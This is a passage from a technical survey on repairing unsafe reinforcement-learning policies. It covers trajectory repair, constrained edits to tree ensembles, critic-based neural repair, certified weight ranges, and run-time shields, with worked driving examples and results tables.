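They also repaired a policy that had to cross three rooms containing lava in a grid world. According to the text, the failure rate over 5,000 tests was 0.16 before the repair and averaged 0.0062 afterwards. However, the axis of the accompanying chart ends at 0.03, so the first figure may be a misprint for 0.016. The repair removed about 96 per cent of the failures if the text is right, and about 61 per cent if the figure should be 0.016. Extra training did not reduce the failures. The repaired policy also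 reached the goal in fewer steps.

### Repairing the recordings first

Corrections can also be made from the unsafe recordings themselves. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) edit each recording until it meets the requirement, then use the edited recordings to guide reinforcement learning.

The requirement is a temporal behaviour tree, which divides a task into subtasks. A node can require its subtasks to happen in sequence, require a certain number to succeed in parallel, or accept any one of them. The leaves are formulas in signal temporal logic, such as "always avoid a collision". If a recording violates the tree, an optimiser looks for a run of the same length that satisfies the tree, obeys a simple model of how the robot moves, and has the smallest distance from the original, summed over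 all steps. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so where possible the method fixes either-or choices in advance, such as which goal to visit, and solves the easier problem that remains.

The policy does not copy the repaired runs. Puranic and colleagues instead give every position p a score F(p), which is high near the repaired runs and drops further beyond a certain distance from them. At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

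γF(next position) − F(present position)

On the grid, a position on a repaired run scores 0.5, and a position one cell away scores 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.18 if that is within the permitted distance. With γ = 0.95, moving onto the run earns a bonus of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.29. Moving away again loses about as much, so the agent cannot gain by going back and forth. Nearly all these terms cancel over a whole run, so this kind of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

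The bonus can therefore speed up learning, but it cannot make an unsafe optimal policy safe. Whether the optimal policy is safe depends on the ordinary reward, which here comes from a monitor that scores how well the agent satisfies the tree.

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with randomly placed obstacles and four moves with no randomness in their outcomes. The agent had to reach the goal and stay there without hitting an obstacle. Puranic and colleagues recorded 50 runs at different stages of another agent's training, so the early ones included collisions and detours. Each repair took less than a second. An agent trained with the bonus learned faster and ended with a higher return than one that received only a sparse reward, and the gap was larger on bigger maps.

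This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repairing the recordings, because the other agent had no recordings and Puranic and colleagues do not report what happens when the same 50 runs guide the agent without repair.

They also tested simulated robots that had to reach goals among 20 hazards, using 50 recordings from an agent trained without any penalty for collisions. A single robot trained with the method reached its goal in every test, at about the same cost as one trained with an expert-designed reward. With two robots, both methods again succeeded in every test, but the cost was 47 per cent lower with the repaired recordings. In both cases the unsafe agent supplied only the recordings and a new agent learned the task, so the method repairs the data but replaces the policy, unless an engineer uses the same reward to continue training the old one.

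### When the corrector is wrong

| | Safety controller | Search and fuzz testing | Repaired recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of corrections | Planning with a model | Successful runs in a simulator | Edits to recorded runs, using a model of motion |
| Where they apply | States reached by the policy and controller together | Near dangerous points on a reference run | Near the recorded runs |
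| Effect of a wrong correction | The policy copies it, and the final check may miss it | The policy may copy it, but new tests can expose the result | Mostly slower learning, if the ordinary reward is right |
| Corrector needed afterwards | Not in the tests | No | No |

An error in the safety controller is hard to notice because the controller also decides when the repair is finished. Suppose its model overestimates how well the car's brakes work. The policy learns to brake as late as the controller does, the controller stops intervening, and the repair counts as a success even though the car will crash. Small errors don't necessarily ruin the repair, since the controller on the roundabout used only a rough model of the car and still produced useful corrections.

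When corrections come from search, the simulator has already run each one, so each has at least one safe run. The main danger is a gap in the search or a difference between the simulator and the real world. The optimiser that edits recordings doesn't test its corrections in this way, and its simple model may produce a path that the robot cannot follow. Puranic and colleagues also warn that when obstacles move between episodes, a repaired position from one layout can conflict with another. The agent can still learn to ignore bad guidance, because it still receives its ordinary reward.

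Direct imitation offers less protection against non-optimal demonstrations. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes a robot that had learned to avoid a small obstacle but collided with a larger one. Retraining took about 15 per cent as many steps as the original training. With optimal demonstrations, every method reached an average success rate above 90 per cent by the end. Results differed with non-optimal demonstrations, and the paper links this to an imitation term that pulls the policy towards whatever behaviour is demonstrated.

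It therefore helps to check corrections before training on them. *Skill-Space Shooting* uses a general-purpose AI model to judge whether each rescue worked. The policy trains only on accepted rescues from completed attempts, and the mistakes that led to those rescues are left out. In tests, the skills rescued 70 to 77 per cent of the attempts that needed help, and the judge was right about whether the task was complete in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Rui and colleagues calculate that three tries would raise the rescue rate to at least 97 per cent, but this assumes that the tries are independent, and a skill that fails once in an awkward position may well fail there again.

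Checking corrections matters even more when the policy writes them itself. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) has a language model propose eight repairs for each of its own failures. The proposals suit the errors that the model makes, but many are unsafe, invalid, incomplete or refusals of the task. A separate verifier therefore filters them before training.

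If the training works, the policy can operate without its corrector and may outperform it. Rui and colleagues tested their policies with the detector, judge and skills switched off. On the drink-making task, the policy completed 71 per cent of the work, compared with 39 per cent when a person directed the same skills one after another. An engineer may still keep a safety controller as a permanent override, because a policy that needed no help in the sampled runs may need it in situations they didn't include.

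## Can chosen decisions be changed while the rest is preserved?

Further training and imitation make better decisions more likely, but neither guarantees a different decision in any particular state. A constrained edit guarantees a different decision at every listed fault, because the solver is limited to parameter changes that produce one. How hard it is to find such an edit depends on how the policy stores its decisions. Cascioli and colleagues work with tree ensembles, where only a few numbers determine the decision in a given state.

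### Editing a small tree ensemble

A decision tree sorts each state into one of its leaves through a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below 4. In a tree-ensemble policy, every leaf holds a score for each action. The policy adds up each action's scores from the leaves that the state reaches, one per tree, and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the speeding car can only accelerate or brake, and its policy consists of two trees. One uses the speed and the other uses the number of free cells ahead.

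| Tree | Leaf | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Below 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 or more | 3 | 1 |
| Distance | Fewer than 12 free cells | 0 | 4 |
| Distance | 12 or more free cells | 2 | 1 |

At speed 5 with 20 free cells, accelerating scores 3 + 2 = 5 and braking scores 1 + 1 = 2. The policy accelerates, which is a fault because the car can no longer stop in time. To make the policy brake, the solver has to change the four scores involved by more than 3 in total. With a safety margin of 0.1, the smallest edit totals 3.1.

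One such edit lowers the score for accelerating at speed 4 or more from 3 to −0.1. The total is then 1.9 for accelerating and 2 for braking, so the car brakes. It also brakes in every other state that reaches the same two leaves. This removes a fault that nobody listed, accelerating at speed 6 with 25 free cells. But the car now also brakes at speed 5 with 100 free cells, where accelerating is safe.

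The solver could instead lower the score for accelerating with 12 or more free cells from 2 to −1.1. This edit is the same size and fixes the same fault, but it also affects slow cars. When a stationary car has a clear road ahead, accelerating now scores 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 and braking scores 2, so the car never sets off. The solver minimises the change to the scores, not to the decisions, so it doesn't rule out this edit.

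### The general method

Write v for the original leaf scores, v′ for the new ones and score′(s, a) for the new total of action a in state s. Cascioli and colleagues solve the following problem:

- minimise Σ |v′ − v|
- subject to score′(s, a) < max over b ≠ a of score′(s, b), for every listed fault (s, a)

The condition requires at least one other available action to beat the faulty one, without saying which. To express this, the solver sets a switch z_b to 0 or 1 for each alternative b:

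score′(s, a) < score′(s, b) + M · (1 − z_b), with Σ z_b ≥ 1

M is a very large number, so the condition always holds when the switch is 0. When the switch is 1, the term with M disappears and b must score higher than a. Since each total is a sum of leaf scores, the result is a mixed integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist.

Each trained ensemble had 20 trees with at most 32 leaves per tree, or up to 640 leaves. A fault reaches only 20 of these, one per tree, and the solver can ignore every leaf that no listed fault reaches.

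A neural network uses the same weights in every state. The weights in successive layers multiply each other, so an action's score is no longer a plain sum of the unknowns. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* describes earlier methods that keep the problem manageable by editing only one layer at a time in networks with piecewise linear activations. The navigation policy in that paper has two hidden layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those two layers alone.

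Tree edits can fail if the trees do not distinguish between two states that need different decisions. Suppose that in another state the car also has a speed of at least 4 and at least 12 free cells, but a lorry is following it closely, so braking is the fault there. Both states reach the same leaves, so no choice of scores can make the policy brake in one and accelerate in the other.

The solver then identifies a minimal set of conditions that contradict each other, and the method trains an extra tree that separates the states involved. All the scores in the new tree start at 0, so adding it doesn't change any decisions. Cascioli and colleagues prove that repeating this step eventually makes the problem solvable.

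The paper compares this method with penalty trees, which handle one fault each. A penalty tree checks whether the current state matches the faulty state in every variable, and if so, it subtracts enough from the faulty action's score to rule that action out. In the car example, it would subtract slightly more than 3 from the score for accelerating at speed 5 with 20 free cells. The policy would still accelerate at speed 5 with 19 free cells, which is also a fault. Penalty trees leave all other decisions unchanged, but each fault on the list adds a tree to the ensemble.

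### Finding the faults

An edit needs a list of faults, and an edited policy may commit new ones. Cascioli and colleagues therefore repeat a loop of four steps:

1. Run the policy from many starting states, favouring random outcomes that lead towards failure, and collect the unsafe runs. This is the fuzzing step.
2. Find the faults on those runs.
3. Add the new faults to the list and edit the leaf scores.
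4. When no new faults turn up, use a verifier to check whether any unsafe run remains. If one does, return to step 2 with that run.

Every edit guarantees a different decision at each listed fault. The list keeps all earlier faults, so later edits cannot bring them back. *VESPA* also starts from counterexamples, but it fine-tunes the policy and does not provide this guarantee.

Step 2 requires deciding whether individual states lie in the safe region. Schmalz and Jain show that the best existing algorithm for this can take exponential time, and they present a practical alternative.

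For step 4, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, provide a verifier that merges many states into each abstract state. The abstract model contains every run the real policy can produce, and may contain others, so if it has no unsafe run, the policy is safe. Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, instead store sets of states as compact diagrams and compute all the successors of a set at once. They report that this takes less time and verifies more policies.

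Cascioli and colleagues prove two theorems about the loop, both of which assume a finite number of states and unlimited time and memory. The first is that repeating steps 1 to 3 eventually fixes every fault, provided that fuzzing can produce every possible run, fault analysis finds every fault on a run, and the editing step can always fix the faults it receives. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, because fuzzing finds runs by random sampling.

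The second theorem also covers step 4. If a safe policy exists and the verifier is complete, meaning that it finds an unsafe run whenever one exists, the loop ends with a safe policy. If no safe policy exists, the loop might never end, because the verifier could keep returning an unsafe run that contains no faults for the editing step to fix.

### Results on 13 domains

Ten of the test domains had discrete states, and three were control tasks with continuous states. The domains included stacking blocks, driving a truck along a line of locations that was sometimes icy, and Beluga, in which parts that arrive by plane must go to a factory in the right order. The original ensembles had learned by imitating neural policies.

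Fuzzing used up to 10,000 starting states. Cascioli and colleagues then measured safety on 10,000 others, except in tasks with too few starting states. They counted a starting state as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe run. They checked this exhaustively where they could and otherwise sampled 100 runs. The table gives percentages for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Unsafe starts before | After leaf edits | After penalty trees | Goals reached before | After leaf edits |
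|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 69.4 | 100 |
| One-way truck, large | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 |
| One-way truck, large, icy with parking | 99.9 | 21.1 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Two-way truck, large | 80.9 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way truck, small, icy | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Following another car | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 |
| Eight blocks, version CI | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
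| Eight blocks, version CA | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 |

The share of unsafe starts fell in every task where the loop produced a repaired policy and a safe policy existed. In one icy domain no safe policy exists, because the truck can slide past its packages whatever it does.

Cascioli and colleagues conclude that making the policies safer did not reduce how often they reached their goals, except in the block-stacking tasks. Their figures also show a slight drop on the small icy two-way task. In several other tasks, the original policy never reached its goal, so those tasks cannot show whether the edits preserve useful behaviour.

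The results for blocks show that an edit can change decisions it was meant to preserve. In version CI, fixing a single fault lowered the share of runs that reached the goal by 14 percentage points, and Cascioli and colleagues report that repairing the block-stacking policies led to cyclic behaviour. A penalty tree for the same fault also removed all the unsafe starts, and 92.8 per cent of runs still reached the goal.

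In the car-following task, the repair worked because of this spread. Penalty trees for 2,224 faults did not reduce the share of unsafe starts in the test, while leaf edits for the same faults reduced it to zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalty trees, since the list of faults came from a loop that used leaf edits. A loop that used penalty trees would also have collected the new faults that its own policies produced.

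Most edits took the solver less than a second and needed no extra trees. The exception was Beluga, where the solver took 45 hours with 5 jigs and the method added 19 trees to the original 20. With 6 jigs, the solver ran out of time.

Verification was the main bottleneck. Across all 47 versions of the tasks, the verifiers proved nine repaired policies safe and ran out of time or memory on most of the others. Fuzzing alone usually found enough faults, but on the small icy two-way task it left 29.3 per cent of the starts unsafe. The unsafe runs found by the verifier helped reduce this to zero.

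### Repairing a neural policy and its critic together

Boetius and Leue repair neural policies using a list of starting states from which the policy fails, instead of a list of faulty decisions. They require the whole run to become safe but don't specify which decision along it should change.

They give every state a safety score, which is negative only if the state is unsafe. The lowest score in a run measures how safe the run is, and it is the value of the state where the run starts. For the speeding car, the score could be the number of free cells ahead, or a negative number if the car would have passed the wall. If the car accelerates from speed 5 and then brakes, its scores are 20, 14, 9, 5, 2, 0 and −1, so the value of the starting state is −1. If it brakes immediately, the value is 10.

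An optimiser would have to simulate a whole run to check each candidate policy. Calculating how each weight affects the run is also unstable, because the policy acts at every step and small effects can compound. An effect that grows by half at each step is over 600 million times larger after 50 steps. Boetius and Leue therefore train a safety critic, a network that estimates the value directly.

The critic can be wrong too. If it estimates a value of 3 for a starting state whose true value is −1, the optimiser won't correct the policy there. Boetius and Leue therefore alternate between two repairs. They first retrain the critic to give a negative value to every listed starting state from which the policy still fails. They then change the policy to maximise return while keeping the critic's estimate at every listed state at or above 0. The new policy may still fail in a way that the critic's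 estimates miss, so they repeat both steps until the runs from all the listed states are safe. They then search for new counterexamples.

Repair can loop forever, because the critic may forget the first policy's failures when it learns about the second's, and the policy can then return to its original weights. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

The method as written also has a gap. The critic's only input is a state, so its estimate for a given start state does not change when the policy's weights change. An optimiser therefore cannot use the estimate to find which changes to the policy would help. An implementation would need a critic that also takes the proposed action as input.

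Boetius and Leue report no experiments, and they assume that every action has only one possible outcome. If the search for counterexamples uses a complete verifier and the algorithm stops, the final policy is safe, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to stop.

### Using a predictive model to constrain a copied policy

SARP, the method in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, does have experimental results. It starts with a policy that copies human demonstrations. A second network predicts the consequence of an action, such as a collision or the pressure on a foot. Let g be the amount by which the prediction exceeds a limit, or 0 if it stays within the limit. For each state in the demonstrations, the repair minimises

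(change in the policy's action)² + k₁ · g + (k₂ / 2) · g²

The first term keeps the repaired policy close to the copied one, and the other two penalise predicted violations. The weights k₁ and k₂ increase each round until no state in the demonstrations has a predicted violation. The method can change all layers at once, but it provides no guarantee for other states or when the prediction is wrong.

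In the paper's opening example, about 39 per cent of the copied policy's runs were unsafe. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach different rooms in a hospital. The researchers recorded half an hour of demonstrations and trained the collision model on three hours of random driving. They compared SARP with two safe training methods, CPO and DDPG with a safety layer, across 200 test runs, and started all the methods from the same copied policy.

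| Policy | Runs that reached the goal | Safe samples | Simulated driving after the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 68.7% | 74.4% | None |
| SARP | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3 hours |
| Safe training, short | 72.1–78.2% | 97.2–99.8% | 3–6 hours |
| Safe training, long | 90.4–96.8% | 99.4–99.9% | 18–33 hours |

A sample is a single moment in a run, and it counts as unsafe if an obstacle is less than 0.3 metres away. The figure of 97.8 per cent is therefore the share of moments that were safe, not the share of runs. SARP reached the most goals with little driving, but 2.2 per cent of its samples were unsafe, compared with at most 0.6 per cent after long safe training.

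The collision model's accuracy affected task success more than safety. When accuracy fell below 96 per cent, fewer than 90 per cent of runs reached the goal, although over 94 per cent of the samples stayed safe. The paper describes this model as using only the robot's distance readings. That description is probably incomplete, because a repair can reduce predicted collisions only if the prediction also depends on the robot's action, as it does in the paper's general definition.

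The researchers also repaired the controller of a powered lower-leg prosthesis and tested it on one person. Depending on the test, the repaired controllers either kept the heel pressure below 50 newtons per square centimetre or limited how quickly the ankle angle changed. On recorded test data, the repair corrected at least 99 per cent of the unsafe samples, but it also raised the error in the predicted ankle movement by 2 to 30 per cent in situations that had already been safe.

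### Keeping a policy safe during later updates

Training a repaired policy for a new task can undo the repair. To prevent this, *SafeAdapt* computes a range for every weight such that any policy whose weights stay within these ranges remains safe on the old task. The method needs a policy that is already safe, so it cannot make the repair itself. In the experiments, the researchers first fine-tuned each policy on a list of safe actions until it was safe.

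The method labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The agent must always take its policy's most probable action, and the policy counts as safe if that action is safe in every safety-critical state.

This definition covers only the next step, so accelerating at speed 5 with 20 free cells counts as safe. The method also assumes that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action, which excludes the moment just before an unavoidable crash. As future work, the paper suggests deriving the labels from a shield so that they could cover several steps.

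Suppose that in some state the safe action scores 2w₁ and the unsafe one scores 2w₂. If w₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2 and w₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the safe action scores at least 1.6 and the unsafe one at most 1, so the policy always chooses the safe action in that state. In a deep network, the method calculates such bounds layer by layer. They become looser with each layer, so the certified ranges may exclude many safe policies.

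When a state has several safe actions, the method checks whether their combined probability is greater than M / (1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions. If it is, at least one safe action has a probability above 1 / (1 + M), and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. A simple majority would not guarantee this. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe actions total 0.61, which is below the threshold of 2/3, and the policy takes the unsafe action.

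*SafeAdapt* looks for the largest ranges that pass this test in every safety-critical state. During later training, it moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end. Every resulting policy is therefore safe on the old task, but the ranges may not contain a policy that does the new task well.

The researchers tested this on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the apples also move between tasks. The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

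| Environment and method | Safe critical states, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1 |
| Poisoned Apple, fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

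On Frozen Lake, the certified ranges prevented a serious loss of safety without lowering the reward on the new task. On Poisoned Apple, all the methods produced only safe runs on the old task, so the guarantee made a difference only in states that those runs did not visit. *SafeAdapt*'s certificate protects safety but not other useful behaviour, and the method kept less than half of the 1.96 reward that the original policy had earned on the old task.

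On an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, the certified policies solved the new task in 88 per cent of repetitions, while the other methods always solved it. The 88 per cent and its standard deviation are consistent with seven successes in eight repetitions, although the paper reports ten repetitions. The method also has to list every safety-critical state, so it works only for finite, discrete tasks.

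### Three different guarantees

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults fixed | A different decision in every listed state | Whether the new decisions are safe, and whether other faults remain |
| Whole policy verified | No unsafe run from any permitted start, according to the model | Errors in the model and later changes to the policy |
| Safety kept under updates | Every policy within the certified ranges is safe on the old task | Safety on the new task, and performance on either task |

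None of these guarantees implies the next. On the large icy one-way task with parking, Cascioli and colleagues fixed all 2,431 listed faults, but the policy was still unsafe from 21.1 per cent of the starts. On Frozen Lake, the original policy was safe in every critical state, but after ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, it ran safely on the old one in only one of ten repetitions.

Minimising an edit also makes it easier for later training to undo. In the two-tree example, braking wins by only 0.1 after the repair. If later training changes each of the four scores involved by slightly more than 0.025 in the wrong direction, the car will accelerate again. Requiring braking to win by 1 would increase the edit's size from 3.1 to 4, but each score could then change by almost 0.25 before the car accelerated again.

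## When is it better to override the policy at run time?

A shield checks each action the policy proposes, whatever weights produced it. The engineer therefore doesn't need access to the weights, and later training cannot undo the shield as it can undo an edit to the weights. The engineer does need a reliable way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and enough time to apply it at every step.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) defines this check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if a verifier can show that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes. An agent that starts in a state with a verified action and takes only verified actions will therefore always have another one available. The check must never accept an unsafe action, but it may reject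 a safe one, because the verifier often uses a simplified model that allows for more outcomes than can really occur.

When the speeding car has speed 5 and 20 free cells, φ is 1 for braking and for holding the speed. It is 0 for accelerating, because the car then couldn't stop in time even with full braking.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If there are finitely many actions, it sets the probabilities of the unsafe ones to 0 and scales up the others:

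π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / p

where p is the probability that the original policy chooses a safe action in state s. Replacement lets the policy choose freely and steps in only if the chosen action fails the check. It then substitutes either a random safe action or the action of a failsafe controller, such as one that always brakes. Projection also waits for the policy's choice, but substitutes the safe action closest to it.

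Suppose the car's policy brakes with probability 0.05, holds its speed with probability 0.15 and accelerates with probability 0.8.

| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Replacement by braking | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

All four remove the fault, but they produce different driving and have different requirements. Masking has to find all the safe actions, or at least a large set of them, in every state. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "turn left" and "pick up the box", and it usually has to solve an optimisation problem at each step. Replacement with a failsafe controller needs to check only the proposed action, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the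 only feasible option when there is too little time to work out the whole safe set.

One proposed form of masking for continuous actions shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If accelerations normally run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, the method halves every action. A proposed action of 0.4 becomes 0.2, although 0.4 was safe. A policy trained with this rescaling can learn to allow for it, but a policy trained without it hasn't, so the method is better suited to training a new policy than to repairing a finished one.

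### Does a shield repair the policy?

Adding a shield can be seen as just as much a repair as changing the weights, because a safety requirement concerns what the agent does, and a shield changes that. It alters the agent's action probabilities, and therefore its Markov chain and its risk. Someone watching a self-driving car slow down cannot tell whether a shield or a retrained network caused it.

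However, the shield prevents the crash without changing the policy's tendency to accelerate. If the shield makes the car brake, the car has speed 4 and 16 free cells one step later. Accelerating is now safe again, so the shield allows it, but has to intervene again at the next step. If somebody copies the network into another car without the shield, the original risk returns.

It seems fair to call the policy and shield together a repaired system, as long as nobody runs the policy without the shield. The shield's intervention rate then matters as much as the system's risk, because it indicates how much of the safety depends on the shield.

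### Training with a shield in place

Krasowski and colleagues searched 620 papers and found 47 whose methods guarantee safety during both training and operation. They then compared masking, replacement and projection by training agents with five reinforcement-learning algorithms to balance a simulated pendulum and stabilise a simulated quadrotor. All the methods kept the agents safe, and replacement performed best on average.

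Replacement is also the simplest method to add to a finished policy, but the benchmark doesn't test that use, because its agents trained with the shield and could adapt to it. Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near a balanced position, which is usually safe, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where the best route passes close to danger.

When a policy trains with a shield, the reward can be credited to the action the policy proposed or to the one the shield substituted. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns a good reward. If the reward is credited to accelerating, the policy learns that proposing it does no harm. The reward can be credited to braking instead, but this suits only algorithms that can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. In the benchmark, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever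 the shield overrode the policy improved performance.

### Several unsafe actions, one safe action

Projection makes the credit problem worse. Suppose the car can choose any acceleration between −1 and 1, but only values of −0.5 or below are safe in its current state. Projection changes proposals of 0.2 and 0.9 to −0.5, so both lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the best acceleration is −0.8, a policy that proposes 0.9 gets no training signal to lower its proposals.

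The filter's effect on training depends on where the engineer puts it. The engineer can treat it as part of the environment, in which case the training algorithm records that the policy proposed 0.9 but observes the result of −0.5. The algorithm's estimate of an action's value should then be flat across all the unsafe proposals, which leaves no slope to follow. In practice the estimate is never perfect, and its errors may provide enough slope for learning to continue.

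The other option is to build the filter into the policy as a final layer and compute how each weight affects the executed action. Write Φ(u) for the result of projecting a proposal u. By the chain rule, the effect of a weight θ is

dΦ/dθ = dΦ/du · du/dθ

For every unsafe u in the example, Φ(u) is −0.5, so dΦ/du is 0 and the weights receive no correction. With several action dimensions, the correction loses only the part perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

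Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that use stochastic policies and estimate the value of states rather than actions. The designs differ for algorithms with deterministic policies.

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty of w · (u − Φ(u))². The penalty falls from 1.96w at 0.9 to 0.49w at 0.2, so training now pushes the policy towards the safe range. When the filter is part of the policy, one can add the same squared distance to the training loss, but this pushes the policy only as far as the boundary at −0.5. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also tried a separate network that predicts all future penalties, which can move the policy further inside the safe range.

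The table shows average returns for TD3, a deterministic algorithm, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among four penalty weights, which somewhat overstates how well the remedies perform.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
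| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Heating and battery control | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Building the filter into the policy without a remedy did clearly worse than leaving it in the environment on three of the four tasks. Adding a remedy let it match or beat that alternative, but training took between 3 and 12 times as long. Leaving the filter in the environment looks like the sensible starting point for most engineers.

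A policy trained behind a filter may learn little about safety. On the quadrotor task, the filter in the environment intervened 194 times per episode on average, and no variant averaged more than 200, so it was apparently correcting almost every action. The strongest penalty cut interventions to 46 and also raised the return. On the heating task, a penalty weight of 1 cut interventions from 17 to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task, the strongest penalty raised interventions from 84 to 97 and lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1.

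### Running the shield only where the policy may fail

A shield normally checks every action, including the many that are already safe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this slows execution. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best per task. None collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs for which each would act unsafely. On the simpler task, Particle World, a shield eliminated the collisions by overriding between 5 and 11 per cent of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute.

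Their method works out beforehand where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A sampling procedure divides the possible inputs into regions where the policy seems to act safely and regions where it has found a failure.
2. A verifier checks every region that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into a much smaller number that a program can search quickly.
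4. At run time, the program calls the shield only if the present input lies in one of the merged regions.

Merging may sweep in some safe inputs. The shield then runs more often than it has to, but the guarantee survives.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with the guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
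| Share of steps on which the guided shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |

The times are multiples of the time without any shield. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification on Mapless Navigation to save time, so the savings there come with only a probabilistic guarantee. In Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. The verified result also applies to only one set of weights, so anyone who trains the policy further has to verify it again. Unlike an ordinary shield, the method is therefore not independent of later training.

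A 40-fold slowdown matters only if decisions then miss their deadline. The driving policy that Zhou and colleagues repaired would still be fast enough if each decision took 40 times as long, but their planning controller was too slow.

### Shields without an exact model

Overriding a policy at run time assumes that somebody can tell which actions are safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, learns part of that knowledge instead. It trains one policy for the task and a backup policy only to minimise risk. Training penalises a violation equally whether it comes early or late, so discounting does not hide distant harm.

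At each step t, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below a threshold εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds must add up to no more than the risk bound λ, so in an episode of T steps each can be λ/T.

If the transition probabilities are known, RECREG can compute the risk exactly and guarantee safety from the first step of training. Otherwise, it can estimate the probabilities from experience, which gives a statistical guarantee, or learn the risk directly with a safety critic. The critic's estimates are proven to converge, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate early in training. The safety theorem also requires the backup policy to meet the bound from every starting state. Overriding cannot help if the backup policy is too risky from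 one of those states.

Checking each action against its own threshold makes the shield cautious. With a bound of 0.05, it would always block the short route for the two-route robot, so the robot would earn 4 instead of the 4.58 it can earn by mixing the routes. Dividing the bound equally between steps reduces the reward further. In a six-step episode, each threshold is about 0.008, so the shield would block an action with a risk of 0.03 even if it were the only risky action in the episode.

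In a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Sauer (2025) compared learned shields with constrained training. The constrained methods were PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO, which is designed to stay close to the cost limit at every update. One of the shields, SEditor, is a second policy that modifies the first policy's actions. Another, SPICE, learns a model of the environment and uses it to correct actions over the next few steps. Sauer ended every episode at the first violation, so a limit on the expected cost was also a limit on the probability of a violation.

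On four robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium with a generous limit of 0.394, SEditor often achieved a return 20 to 30 per cent higher than the other methods while staying close to the limit, and CPO was the safest. On one of these tasks, only CPO stayed within a stricter limit of 0.1, and neither CPO nor SEditor could solve the task with a limit of 0.01. SEditor's higher return may be partly due to its much larger networks.

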